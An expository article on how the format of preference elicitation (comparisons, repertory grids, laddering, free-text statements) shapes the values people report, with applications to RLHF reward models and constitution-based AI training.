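# How the Format of Preference Elicitation Shapes the Values People Report

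## Values, preferences and the format of a question

Preference elicitation means getting people to state what they want, or show it by their choices, so that someone else can act on it. Psychologists, market researchers and survey organizations have done it for decades, and AI companies now do it to train their models. They all face the problem that people answer differently depending on how the question is asked.

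In an invented example, Ines runs a plant nursery and uses an AI assistant to answer customers' emails. A researcher wants to know what she values in the assistant and tries three methods. He first shows her three replies to the same customer and asks which she would send and how it differs from the others. She picks one because it is "short rather than long". In a second session, he asks why short replies matter to her, and then why each reason she gives matters. She says that short replies let her clear the inbox before the shop opens, that this saves her from paying someone else to do it, and that she likes to run the nursery without depending on other people. Independence is the last reason she gives. A week later, he asks her to describe what she values in a paragraph of her own. She writes that the assistant should be honest, keep things short, and never tell a customer that a plant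 is safe for dogs unless she has checked.

As far as anyone can tell, Ines has neither lied nor changed her mind. But a developer who saw only her first answer would shorten the assistant's replies, while one who saw only her second might have the assistant teach her to do more herself, and neither developer would learn about the dogs.

### Value, preference and format

A *value* is something a person treats as important across many situations and uses to judge options. This definition condenses a longer one from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who built one of the most widely used value questionnaires. His *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2023) lists six features that most theorists accept: values are beliefs tied to feeling, refer to desirable goals, hold across situations, serve as standards, are ranked by people in order of importance, and guide action through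 that ranking. The ranking usually guides action through trade-offs, since most actions serve some values at the expense of others.

A *preference* is narrower than a value. It is one person's ranking of particular options, such as Ines's pick among three emails. Independence is a value for Ines if it influences not only that pick but also how she hires and borrows.

Preferences are weak evidence about values, because different values can lead to the same choice. Schwartz illustrates this with a survey by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, which asks people to choose among goals for their country. Someone who puts freedom of speech first may value tolerance, or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears government control.

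The *elicitation format* is everything the asker sets: the material shown, the question, the follow-up questions, and the form the answer must take. Ines's three sessions differed in all four.

| | Comparison | "Why" interview | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material shown | Three replies to one email | Her own earlier answer | None |
| Question | Which would you send, and how does it differ? | Why is that important to you? | What do you want from the assistant? |
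| Follow-ups | None | The same question, until she has no further reason | None |
| Form of answer | A pick and a short phrase | A chain of reasons | Free text |
| What she reported | Short rather than long | Independence | Honesty, shortness, a rule about dogs |

Changing one item in a questionnaire can change its results. Inglehart's short questionnaire sorts people into materialists, who put economic and physical security first, and post-materialists, who put freedom and self-expression first. It offers four goals, one of which is "fighting rising prices". Schwartz cites work by Clarke and colleagues from 1999, who replaced that goal with "creating more jobs" and found that the number of people classed as materialists changed substantially. The jobs item yields more materialists when unemployment is high, and the prices item yields more when inflation is high, so the questionnaire was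 partly measuring economic conditions as well as the lasting values it was meant to measure.

Schwartz also objects to the answer format of many surveys, which ask people to agree or disagree with statements. He argues that agreement does not reveal importance, since a person can agree with a dozen statements and care about only two of them.

### Abstract and concrete answers

Consumer researchers sort what people say about products into three levels, which Reynolds and Gutman (1988) call attributes, consequences and values in *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation*. An attribute is a feature of the product, a consequence is what the feature does for the person, and a value is the personal end that the consequence serves. One woman in a study of salty snacks started from the attribute "flavored chip". The strong taste meant that she ate less, a consequence that kept her from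 getting fat and gave her a better figure. The better figure mattered for self-esteem, the value at the top. The underlying means-end chain theory treats each level as a means to the one above.

Ines's answers fit the same scheme, with shortness as an attribute, a cleared inbox as a consequence and independence as a value. A *concrete value* is a reported value tied to an observable feature or a particular situation, and an *abstract value* is one that refers to a general end or quality. Consequences fall in between, and the boundaries are not sharp. *Discussing Laddering Application by the Means-End Chain Theory* (Veludo-de-Oliveira, Ikeda and Campomar, 2006) describes a later version of the scheme that splits every level in two, so that price and color count as concrete attributes while style and brand count as abstract ones.

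Some question formats tend to elicit surface features, while others tend to elicit more personal answers. Reynolds and Gutman recount a study of convenience restaurants in which people compared the restaurants three at a time. People drew distinctions such as hamburgers versus chicken, and the interviewers could not get from there to anything more personal. The researchers then kept the same trios but supplied an occasion, such as a mother wanting to stop for lunch on the way home from shopping with young children. Reynolds and Gutman recommend this change because it makes people think about what a difference would mean for them. Their evidence is practitioners' experience, without a count of answers, but it suggests that people can get beyond surface features when comparing examples.

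Some answers are hard to sort, such as Ines's word "honest". Schwartz uses honesty as a model case of a value that holds at work, in sports, in politics and with strangers. Ines may mean it in that sense, or she may equally mean one habit, that the assistant admits when the stock list is out of date. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) uses the philosophical term *thick concepts* for such words because they both describe and evaluate, whereas "good" does little but evaluate. Value theorists have also disagreed about how to classify qualities like honesty. The psychologist Milton Rokeach counted ways of behaving as a separate class of "instrumental" values. Schwartz finds no support for treating modes of conduct as values, yet his own list includes "honest" as an expression of benevolence. Someone coding Ines's paragraph from the word alone would have to guess what she meant,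 but asking her for an example would probably settle it.

Ines's rule about dogs is very concrete, since it covers one kind of claim in one shop. But a mistake could kill an animal, and she might well rank the rule above everything else she wrote. An analyst who classifies concrete answers as "style" and abstract ones as "ethics" would misclassify it.

### Is an answer a report or a construction?

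Researchers hold two broad views of how people answer questions like the ones Ines got. On the *stored* view, she already had the preference or value and reported it. On the *constructed* view, she formed it while answering, from whatever the question brought to mind.

Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, distinguishes three views of values with a joke about baseball umpires that he takes from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. The first umpire calls the pitches as he sees them. On this view, values exist the way body temperature does, and people read them with some error. The second calls them as they are, which corresponds to people knowing their values as directly as they know the multiplication table. The third says the pitches are nothing until he calls them, which corresponds to people constructing their values when asked. The first two are both versions of the stored view,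 but they differ on how accurately people read their values.

The views make different predictions about a change of format. The standard theory of rational choice assumes *procedure invariance*: a person who ranks x above y under one method of asking will rank x above y under any equivalent method. If people know their preferences exactly, their answers should always satisfy this assumption. If people have true preferences but read them imprecisely, their answers will sometimes violate it through error, and more care or a better instrument should make the methods agree. If people construct their preferences, the ranking itself should shift in a direction that can be predicted from the features each format emphasizes, and there need not be a true ranking to recover.

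Slovic reviews some 25 years of experiments and concludes that people construct their preferences when asked for them. His main evidence is the preference reversal, in which people choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they turned down. But he limits the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. A person who has bought the same coffee for ten years presumably has a preference to recall. Choosing between an AI assistant's replies falls somewhere between these cases, but analogies can't show where.

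Ines's three answers don't show whether she formed her values when asked, because the three questions were not equivalent. She may already have held all of those values and mentioned different ones in response to each question. A test needs two formats that should produce the same ranking but do not. Interview evidence is also ambiguous. Reynolds and Gutman report that people asked why a feature matters often have no ready reason. They assume that the person has a reason but is not conscious of it, and advise the interviewer to ask what would happen if the feature were missing. A constructivist can instead infer that no reason existed until somebody asked for one.

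Both views may also be right, but about different things. Slovic's experiments concern rankings of particular options, whereas Schwartz's theory concerns a small set of broad goals. Ines could have cared about independence since childhood and still have made up her mind about the three emails on the spot.

Because the format of a question can shape the answer, the asker bears some responsibility for the preference reported. Slovic quotes an argument he made with Robin Gregory and Sarah Lichtenstein that people who design surveys to put a money value on the environment work more like architects, who have to defend what they build, than like archaeologists, who uncover what is already there. The philosopher MacLean, whose work Slovic also discusses, applies this idea to medicine. He argues that a doctor who informs a patient and frames her options helps to form the preference he then defers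 to.

### How human judgments train an AI model

A large language model first learns to predict how text continues, which does not by itself make it useful or safe. Developers then adjust its behavior with *training signals*, meaning any human judgments or statements they use to do this. The two methods below use very different kinds of answers.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a language model usually writes two responses to a prompt and a rater picks the better one. Developers use many such picks to train a *reward model*, a second model that gives any response a numerical score r. Training commonly uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which sets the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters'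 picks as closely as possible. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and further training shifts the language model toward responses that score high. A newer variant, direct preference optimization, drops the separate reward model but learns from the same kind of comparison. The training data would record which reply Ines picked but not why, and only other comparisons could show whether length, tone or accuracy had decided it.

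A *constitution* is a written list of principles that developers use to guide or train a model. The AI company Anthropic has trained its Claude models this way since 2023 and published a new version in January 2026, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, describes as a move away from a simple list. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the text to generate training material: conversations in which the principles might matter, responses that fit them, and rankings of possible responses. This method therefore still uses comparisons, but a model can make them by consulting a document. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally favor explained values and good judgment over strict rules, while keeping some absolute prohibitions. One reason is their present understanding that training a narrow behavior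 can affect a model more broadly. A model that learns always to recommend professional help when emotions come up, even where this does not serve the person, might generalize to being the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person's needs.

Ines's paragraph could go into a constitution almost unchanged, but Askell and colleagues do not expect people's statements to be complete. They ask Claude to attend to a user's immediate desires and final goals, and also to background standards the user might not mention even when asked about those goals, such as staying in the same programming language.

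### Values in alignment research

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, have mostly worked with preferences. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and scored each against a list of questions. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 90% treated values as measurable. Preferences stood in for values in 82% of the papers, and 9% started from principles. Typically, a model produced two responses and a human or another model judged which was better. According to Li, this practice assumes that preferences are concrete manifestations of values, so a machine that matches the preferences also matches the values. Inglehart's survey item on free speech shows how that inference can fail.

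The percentages deserve some caution. Smart and colleagues report average agreement between annotators of around 85%, but their figures for the separate questions average about 70%. Annotators agreed 85.5% of the time on whether a paper treats values as preferences or principles, and 75.1% of the time on whether it defines value at all. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance and runs from 0 at chance level to 1 for perfect agreement, is 0.47 for the first question and only 0.22 for the second, so the finding about preferences is the more reliable of the two. The reviewers started from four much-cited papers, all of which work with human preference data, and drew their sample from papers of 2016 to 2024 that cite them, so the sample was likely to lean toward preferences from the outset. Recent work with constitutions falls outside that period.

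The review also found that 91% of the papers did not specify whose values the model should follow. Ouyang and colleagues were more exact in one of the four starting papers, which describes how they trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to follow instructions. They wrote that their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labelers and researchers, rather than to "human values".

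## The repertory grid: values drawn from comparisons

The repertory grid is an interview method in which people compare examples, say how they differ, and then rate every example on those differences. The psychologist George Kelly introduced it in 1955 as part of *personal construct theory*, which Winter (2026) summarizes in *Personal Construct Psychology*. Kelly thought people work somewhat like scientists. They form hypotheses about what will happen, test them, and either revise them when events prove them wrong or try to avoid being proved wrong. They do this with *constructs*, which are two-ended distinctions such as exciting versus dull. Each person organizes constructs into their own hierarchy, though people from similar cultures may share some constructs.

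### Making a grid

A grid interview has five steps.

1. The interviewer chooses the *elements*, which are the people, objects or responses to compare. Some interviewers let the person choose them.
2. The interviewer shows three elements (a *triad*) and asks how two of them are alike and differ from the third.
3. The person names the likeness and the contrast, which become the two *poles* of a construct.
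4. The interviewer shows another triad and asks for a new construct, and continues until the person runs out of answers or patience.
5. The person rates every element on every construct, often from 1 at one pole to 5 or 7 at the other.

The George Kelly Society's *Repertory Grid Methods* gives the example of a woman comparing her mother, her father and herself. She says that she and her mother trust people, whereas her father always suspects their motives. Trusting versus suspicious becomes one of her constructs, and she might rate her mother 1 and her father 5 on a seven-point scale. With 15 constructs and 10 people, she would make 150 ratings.

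A construct is evidence about a value only when the interviewer knows which pole the person prefers and how much the difference matters to them. The same woman might also produce "young versus old", but that alone would not show that she strives for youth.

### What a 90% match means

Suppose Ines, the nursery owner, compares five replies an AI assistant drafted for a customer who asked whether a fern will survive in a dark hallway. One of her constructs is short versus long, and another is direct versus "buries the answer".

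| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | Reply D | Reply E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (1) to long (5) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Direct (1) to buries the answer (5) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Difference | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A simple way to compare the two constructs is to add up the differences, ignoring minus signs, which gives 2. Ratings from 1 to 5 can differ by at most 4, so the largest possible sum for five replies is 20. The match is 1 − 2/20, or 90%.

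That figure is a little less impressive than it looks, because random ratings would match at about 60%. Two numbers drawn at random from 1 to 5 differ by 1.6 on average, so two random rows of five ratings would differ by about 8 out of a possible 20.

The analyst also has to check the match with one construct reversed, because which pole sits at the 1 end is an accident of the interview. In The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology's *Checking for Reversals*, someone rates seven foods on nice versus nasty and on sweet versus savoury. With "sweet" at the 1 end, the differences sum to 17 out of a possible 28, which suggests a weak link. If the analyst swaps the poles of sweet versus savoury and replaces each rating with 6 minus that rating, the two rows become identical, because this person always finds savoury food nice and sweet food nasty. Reversing Ines's second construct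 cuts her match to 20%, so the analyst should keep the original direction.

Ines's ratings for length and directness nearly match, with longer replies rated as less direct. She may mean much the same thing by both constructs, or she may think that length makes an answer harder to find. She may also distinguish the two but have seen five replies in which they happened to coincide. If the researcher replaced reply E with a short reply that never gets to the point (1 for length, 5 for directness), the differences would sum to 5 and the match would fall to 75%, even though Ines herself had not changed.

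Therapists often read more into such links. The George Kelly Society describes a client who resists seeing himself as happy because he considers happy people superficial and depressed people deep. If that is right, the grid has revealed that he values depth, which he might not have mentioned when asked about his mood. In his doctoral thesis on the method's weaknesses, *The Repertory Grid*, Yorke (1983) accepts that such links may be clues to meaning but objects to treating them as findings about how a person's constructs depend on one another. A statistical match does not show that one construct implies another, that either matters to the person, or that one stands above the other in a hierarchy. To find out whether Ines wants directness for the sake of something else, an interviewer has to ask her, for instance by laddering, which involves repeatedly asking why she prefers one pole.

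### Values that every example shares

All five replies about the fern are honest. Ines cares about honesty, but she has no reason to mention it when comparing any triad of these replies, because it does not separate two of them from the third. She does not mention her rule about dogs either, since none of the replies is about pets. If the researcher added "honest versus dishonest" himself, she would rate all five replies 1. A row of identical ratings does not correlate with anything, so an analyst looking for patterns would probably overlook it.

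This happens because the triad question is about differences between elements, and elements don't differ on a value that they all satisfy or all ignore. A sixth reply assuring the customer that the fern is safe for his dog, when nobody had checked, would probably bring out both honesty and the rule about dogs. But the researcher would have to suspect that such things mattered before thinking to include it.

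Kelly used this effect deliberately. Yorke explains that Kelly chose one triad, made up of a brother, a former friend and a threatening person, to give clients an opening to talk about threat. Some later grid users have claimed that it does not matter how the interviewer picks the triads. Yorke doubts this, because a triad that prompts some distinctions makes others less likely to come up. One remedy he discusses is a balanced design in which every element appears equally often. This prevents a few elements from dominating the comparisons, but it can't bring out a value that all the elements share.

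The kind of element also affects how abstract the answers are. People differ in trust, ambition and warmth, so a grid of parents, friends and former partners tends to produce constructs that sound like values. AI replies differ most visibly in length, tone and layout, so comparing them may produce more concrete constructs. Reynolds and Gutman had this problem with restaurants, where comparisons stopped at hamburgers versus chicken. Yorke cites Collett's suggestion that triads of very dissimilar elements produce constructs higher in the hierarchy, but remarks that such constructs might equally be called vague. He also suspects that general elements encourage people to say how things ought to be, which may not match how they judge particular cases. An abstract answer from a grid may therefore reflect the choice of elements as much as the person.

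Many grids include as an element the *ideal self*, the person one would like to be, which helps to separate values from mere distinctions. If the woman in the earlier example rates her ideal self 2 on trusting versus suspicious, the interviewer learns which pole she prefers and also that she does not want to be as trusting as possible. Ines's grid could similarly include an "ideal reply". Her rating of its length would show whether she wants the shortest reply available or just a fairly short one.

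### A grid of two assistants and a human

Doyle, Edwards and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping Perceptions of Humanness in Speech-Based Intelligent Personal Assistant Interaction*, used the method to find out how people distinguish speech assistants from human conversation partners. Their three elements were Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and a member of the research team. Each participant asked all three nine set questions, which included requests for a joke, a square root and an opinion of a famous person. Participants then listed the main similarities and differences between the three partners, supplied a contrast for each, and marked where each partner fell on a line between the two poles. The researchers excluded three of the 24 recruits, who had trouble completing the grid unassisted.

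The remaining 21 people produced 266 constructs, which the researchers sorted into eight themes and a small miscellaneous group. The largest theme, with 72 constructs, was what each partner knew. People thought the assistants had facts, while the human had experience and opinions. Another 48 constructs were about personal connection, such as genuine versus ungenuine, 41 were about the content and style of what the partner said, and only 17 were about the voice.

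Comparisons in this study went beyond surface features. Some participants raised the commercial motives behind the assistants, and one described talking to them as a "master-slave type thing". Including a human in the comparison probably helped to bring this out, because a person is an obvious standard for genuineness and equality. A grid of three rival assistants might have been mostly about speed, accuracy and screens. Doyle and colleagues included the human so that the constructs would relate to humanness, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced which differences people put first. With only three elements, every construct came from the same comparison, and they suggest using more in future.

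The study also shows why constructs should not be read as preferences. Participants placed the human at the warm and emotional end of many constructs, but that did not mean they all wanted warmer assistants. Some found small talk from an assistant inappropriate, and one felt "manipulated" when Alexa named a favorite band. These comments gave Doyle and colleagues evidence about preferences that the constructs alone would not have provided.

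### Asking for a difference or an opposite

Interviewers can get the second pole of a construct by asking how the third element differs from the other two, as Kelly originally did, or by asking for the opposite of what those two have in common. Suppose Ines has called two replies friendly. She might say the third differs because it gets to the point, but if the interviewer asked for the opposite of friendly, she would more likely say "cold".

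Epting and colleagues compared the two questions in a 1971 experiment that Yorke reports. They had 43 female undergraduates produce 12 constructs each; 20 students answered the "opposite" question and 23 answered the "difference" question. Five days later, the researchers split each student's constructs into 24 single poles and had her assign half of the same 22 elements to each pole separately. If two poles are true opposites, an element that belongs to one should not belong to the other. The researchers counted an element as a match if the student assigned it to both poles or to neither, and they accepted a construct as two-ended if it had six matches or fewer. 73% of the "opposite" constructs passed, compared with 57% of the "difference" constructs.

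Epting and colleagues suspected that the "difference" question leads people to jump to a pole of another construct. Resnick and Landfield had earlier collected several odd pairs of this kind, such as "clever versus anti-social". Such pairs make rating difficult because a person can be both clever and anti-social, or neither.

For research on values, though, the odd pairs may be more informative. A developer learns almost nothing from "friendly versus cold", since hardly anyone wants a cold assistant. "Friendly versus gets to the point" is a trade-off that Ines faces each time she reads a draft. Yorke similarly says that the "difference" question may produce more personally meaningful distinctions, even though it produces fewer true opposites. Which question is better depends on whether the researcher mainly needs ratings suited to calculation or wants to learn what people weigh against each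 other.

Asking people for opposites does not guarantee that they will use them consistently either. In a study by Mair, ten medical students supplied opposites for four adjectives and then assigned acquaintances to each pole separately. Only 22% of the pairs were close to perfect opposites, and in most cases the two groups of acquaintances overlapped substantially. The students pointed out that people are complex and open to many interpretations. Yorke thinks Mair gave this explanation too little weight.

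### Three examples or two

Kelly used triads because a construct involves both a likeness and a contrast, and three is the smallest number of elements that can show both. Some people find the task unnatural. Fjeld and Landfield switched to pairs after meeting clients who could tell two acquaintances apart but could not say what two of them had in common without first naming a difference. Frost and Braine, who studied tastes, found that three samples overloaded people's memories and tired their palates. Yorke had fewer problems with pairs when he gave grids to groups, but he says pairs tend to draw out dictionary opposites, much as the "opposite" question does.

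Age may also influence the effect of the elicitation method. In *Construct elicitation techniques and the production of interpersonal concepts in children*, kindergarten and second-grade children produced fewer constructs about behavior when comparing pairs than when giving free descriptions. By sixth grade, the method no longer affected the kinds of constructs children produced.

The order of the triads can also matter. Bender gave 60 junior social workers a series of triads, some sharing two elements with the previous triad and others only one. The triads that shared two elements tended to produce less important constructs, presumably because people had already used their best distinction for those elements. The effect was small, and Yorke questions the measure of importance, which came from a statistical analysis of the ratings rather than from what the social workers said about their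 constructs. But he had also noticed that some triads seemed to block people, and that a completely new one often helped them continue.

### Whose words go on the scale

A researcher can skip the triads and supply the constructs, as any rating form with fixed headings does. Grid users disagree about how much this loses. The psychologist Don Bannister called it a pseudo-problem because people have to attach their own constructs to the words, whoever provides them. He argued that people will use the researcher's words just as well as their own if those words are ordinary and describe things that probably matter to them.

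Early experiments seemed to contradict him. Cromwell and Caldwell asked 44 students to rate acquaintances on six constructs of their own and six from other students, and the students gave more extreme ratings on their own constructs. Many researchers took extreme ratings as a sign that a construct was meaningful to the person. But when Warr and Coffman compared 12 elicited constructs with 12 carefully chosen supplied ones, 31 students gave about equally extreme ratings on both. Yorke also distrusts the measure, because a bored respondent may use the ends of the scale to finish sooner.

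In a later and better test, reported in *Differentiation and Sociality in Terms of Elicited and Provided Constructs* (1998), Adams-Webber paired 30 undergraduates who were strangers, let them talk briefly, and had each guess the other's self-ratings. The guesses were significantly more accurate on constructs elicited from the partner than on supplied ones. This suggests that people's own words make their self-image easier for others to infer, though it does not show that those words name what they care about most.

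Yorke's strongest evidence against Bannister is a small study of 29 college lecturers, who judged how likely various qualities were to occur together. Most saw no clear link between being conscientious and being intelligent or creative. Five thought conscientious people were less likely to be either, and seemed to take "conscientious" to mean dull and unimaginative. Averaging the results would have hidden this difference. If a form for rating AI replies had used the word, a high score from those five would have meant that they found the reply dull and unimaginative. Yorke concludes that elicited constructs are generally better, provided that the interviewer also discusses their meaning with the person. He accepts supplied constructs when a researcher needs answers about a particular quality.

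### Yorke's critique and the case for the grid

Yorke encountered these problems when he used the grid in a study of new science teachers, which he began in 1978. He chose it because it seemed likely to bring out their view of teaching without imposing his own. After a year or so, he decided the results were too thin to support any conclusions about the teachers, and he wrote about the grid instead.

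Much of his critique concerns language. He argues that a grid reduces what people mean to labels of a word or two and leaves out the stories, examples and metaphors they use to explain themselves. He also argues that a construct changes its meaning from one element to the next, so the ratings in a row are not measurements on one scale. When Ines rates a reply to a grieving customer as "long", she may mean something different than when she rates a reply about opening hours. The 90% match depends on treating those ratings as comparable.

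Yorke also objects to using statistics to decide when to stop eliciting constructs. Two other grid researchers, Bell and Keen, had offered a measure of when new constructs stop changing the overall pattern of ratings. Yorke argues that a construct can matter a great deal to someone without changing that pattern. In 27 grids from his science teachers, he used a separate test to find each teacher's most important construct. It came from the last third of the interview in 16 cases, the middle third in 12 and the first third in 8, with ties counted more than once. Across all the constructs, however, the order in which they came up was almost unrelated to their importance. This suggests that an important construct can turn up at any point, so an interviewer who stops early may miss it. That could happen even after 15 to 20 constructs, when new information tends to level off, according to the George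 Kelly Society.

Fay Fransella and Bannister had argued in their 1977 manual, six years before Yorke's thesis, that it makes no sense to dispute the validity of the grid as such, because there are many kinds of grid and each is valid if it is useful for its purpose. Grids have had some successes. Fransella and Adams gave them to an arsonist whose fires others had explained as illness, crime or distorted sexuality, and found signs that he saw the fires as retribution for sinners. That is close to discovering a value, one the people treating him had not expected. Yorke agrees that validity depends on purpose but finds usefulness too easy a standard, since almost any grid is useful to somebody. He also cites failures, including a study by Bannister and Bott that did not elicit the crucial constructs in a couple's sexual relationship.

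Winter, who uses grids himself, takes a middle position. He considers the field's reliance on the grid a limitation, citing a 1985 survey that found it in 96% of the field's published empirical studies. But he thinks giving up grids for purely qualitative methods would be just as limiting, because a traditional grid already combines a person's own words with numbers. Yorke would keep the comparisons only as part of a longer conversation and sees more promise in freer methods, such as the character sketches that Kelly had clients write about themselves.

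Neither side can tell from grids alone whether the constructs existed before the interview. According to Science-Education-Research's *The repertory grid technique*, the method assumes a fairly stable system of constructs that the grid can capture. Some of Yorke's teachers told him the procedure made them think in new ways about their work, which suggests that it can change the system as well as record it. He expects this to happen more when the elements are unfamiliar. Ines has judged customers and suppliers for years, but she may never have had to say what separates five drafts by an AI assistant, so she may have first drawn the distinction "buries the answer" in the interview.

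## Laddering: values reached by asking why

A laddering interview can start from any construct in a grid once the interviewer knows which pole the person prefers. It ends when the person has no further answer to "why?".

### Hinkle's thesis

Dennis Hinkle, a doctoral student of Kelly's at Ohio State University, devised the method for his 1965 thesis. According to The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology's *Hinkle's theory of construct implications*, the story goes that Hinkle complained to Kelly that the word "construct" was vague, and Kelly left him to sort it out. Hinkle's solution was to define a construct by its implications. If Ines expects punctual people to be reliable, then for her the construct "punctual versus late" implies "reliable versus unreliable". Hinkle called the implied construct *superordinate*, or higher, and the other *subordinate*.

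He also claimed that people resist change more on their higher, more abstract constructs. He reasoned that people avoid changes that would undo many implications. Ines might have to rethink how she works, borrows and hires if she stopped seeing herself as independent, but little else would have to change if she stopped seeing herself as punctual.

To test his ideas, Hinkle had each participant produce ten constructs by comparing themselves with two people they knew. He asked which pole of each construct they would rather have describe them, and why, which gave him ten higher constructs. He then asked whether a change on each construct would probably cause a change on each of the others. He also presented the constructs in pairs and asked on which one the person would rather stay the same if they had to change on the other. Pairing all 20 constructs gives 190 choices, and the constructs on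 which a person most often chose to stay the same count as the most resistant to change.

Later studies by Fransella and others found, as predicted, that laddered constructs have more implications than the constructs they started from. The resistance measure is harder to interpret because it records what people would want to keep in an imagined choice. Ines, for example, could choose independence every time and still take on a business partner a year later.

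Bannister and Mair gave laddering its name in 1968. The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology's *Laddering* describes it as possibly the most powerful way the field has found to bring out people's values. In an example it gives from the 1990s, Stojnov and colleagues laddered the construct "war versus peace" with Serbs and reached constructs such as "surviving versus being slaughtered". A survey that recorded only a preference for war would not have shown that these people thought the alternative was death.

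The method is hard to use when someone prefers neither pole. Ines might find long replies tedious and short ones curt. Robert Neimeyer, a psychologist who works in Kelly's tradition, developed a variant called *dialectical laddering* for people who see drawbacks at both poles.

### From people to products

Hinkle had participants compare people and asked how they themselves would like to be. Reynolds and Gutman applied the method to products in the 1980s, so their questions had to lead from a brand to a person's values. Bell writes in *Marketing* that consumer researchers who use laddering often cite Kelly but never Hinkle.

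Van Rekom and Wierenga (2002), in *Means-End Relations*, quote a means-end chain from airline research that runs from the type of aircraft, through more space and physical comfort, to accomplishment and self-esteem. An advertiser can use such a chain to present legroom as a means to accomplishment.

The interviewer asks "why" only about selected distinctions, and has some say in which ones are selected. Reynolds and Gutman found that people can typically name only 10 to 12 distinctions within a product category. The interviewer may use their own judgment to choose which of these to ladder, or may ask the person to rate the distinctions by importance and start with the highest rated.

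### Up one ladder and down another

Suppose that Tomas, who repairs bicycles, uses the same AI assistant as Ines. He also prefers short replies to long ones. Asked why, he says that they give customers faster answers. Faster answers matter because he can then decide when to work on bicycles and when to sit at the computer, which he calls having control of his day. Control of his day matters because he left a job in a large firm to be independent. After that he has nothing to add. His ladder is:

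short replies → faster answers → control of my day → independence

An interviewer can also ask for more concrete constructs, which Bannister and Mair called *laddering down*. Landfield later worked out the procedure under the name *pyramiding*. The interviewer asks something like "in what way?" instead of "why?". Asked in what way an assistant could make him more independent, Tomas might say that when it quotes a price for a repair, it should show how it got there, so that he can work out the next price without it. He might well not mention short replies.

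A reply that includes the working is longer than one that gives only the price. Tomas went up the ladder from "short" to "independence" and came down to a feature that makes replies longer. He did not contradict himself, because independence can depend on both. But a developer who kept only the word "independence" could not tell which of the two he wanted, or when. To act on an abstract value, the developer needs at least one concrete answer beneath it, and preferably several.

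Real ladders about software may be less tidy than this one. *Methodological considerations on the means-end chain analysis revisited* (Kilwinger and van Dam, 2021) reports that user-experience studies typically produce less elaborate ladders, with relatively many attributes and few values.

### From many ladders to one map

Researchers usually want to know about a group, so they combine ladders. They first sort people's own words into shared categories, which is called *coding*. They then count how often people go from one category to another and enter the counts in an *implication matrix*. The invented matrix below shows how many of ten shop owners went directly from each means (rows) to each end (columns).

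| | Faster answers | Control of my day | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short replies | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Faster answers | – | 5 | 0 |
| Control of my day | 0 | – | 3 |
| Shows its working | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Independence | 0 | 1 | – |

The *hierarchical value map* shows this matrix as a diagram, with attributes at the bottom, values at the top and a line for each link. To keep it readable, researchers choose a *cut-off* and leave out every link with a lower count. At a cut-off of 1, the map of the shop owners has five links. Raising the cut-off to 3 removes "shows its working", and raising it to 4 also removes independence, so the map then suggests that these owners want control of their day and nothing beyond it.

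Kilwinger and van Dam measured the effect of such choices with real interviews. They used laddering to interview 31 Ugandan banana farmers about where to get planting material and found 420 different direct links, 60% of which were each mentioned by only one farmer. They then counted the links in two ways, both common in published research. The first counts every mention, so a farmer who makes the same link in three ladders adds three to its total. The second counts each farmer only once per link.

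| Cut-off | Links left, counting mentions | Links left, counting farmers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 420 | 420 |
| 2 | 222 | 168 |
| 4 | 109 | 51 |
| 6 | 53 | 24 |

The counting rule also changed how many personal values appeared on the map. A map of 53 links based on mentions contained 15 of the 25 values in the data, while a map of 51 links based on farmers contained only 6. This is probably because ladders from different attributes often merge on the way up. A farmer who starts from four attributes may reach the same consequence each time, so counting mentions counts the steps above it four times. The farmers therefore look much more concerned with values on the first map, although both maps come from the same interviews. Kilwinger and van Dam add that most papers do not state which rule they used.

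Coding matters just as much. When Kilwinger and van Dam merged "improved cultivar" and "traditional cultivar" into "cultivar type", their map showed that the type mattered for disease resistance, but no longer showed that farmers liked traditional plants for their taste and long life and improved ones for their big bunches. Merging "short replies" and "long replies" into "length" would similarly hide a disagreement between users. The coder also decides what counts as a value. Torres, Riba and Freeman (2015), in *Influence of personal values and the adoption of analytical tools*, sorted 84 ladders from ten interviews about business data into 34 categories. They classed "being a leader" as a value and "distinctive competence" as a consequence, though a manager might pursue either for its own sake.

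A value that is missing from the map may still matter to people. Kilwinger and van Dam imagine one group of farmers who link low pesticide use to saving money and to health, and another group who link it only to saving money. The second group may care less about health, or may not know that pesticides can harm it. They may also be organic farmers, for whom the question of how much pesticide to use does not arise.

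### Interviews and questionnaires

In *soft laddering*, the person talks freely and may give several reasons at once, and the interviewer sorts them into chains afterwards. In *hard laddering*, the person has to build one ladder at a time, usually on a written form, with each answer more abstract than the last. Kilwinger and van Dam report that the usual advice is to use soft laddering for exploratory studies with fewer than 50 people.

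Soft interviews can reveal differences that a list of preferred features would miss. In *Maize variety traits for different needs*, Garcia-Medina, Kilwinger and colleagues (2026) interviewed 82 Kenyan farmers for about an hour and a half each. Women and men preferred similar attributes in maize seed but had different reasons for wanting them. The attributes farmers used to tell seed packages apart in groups of three were not always the ones they valued most when choosing what to plant. To allow for this, Garcia-Medina and colleagues had asked farmers, before laddering, whether anything else mattered to them.

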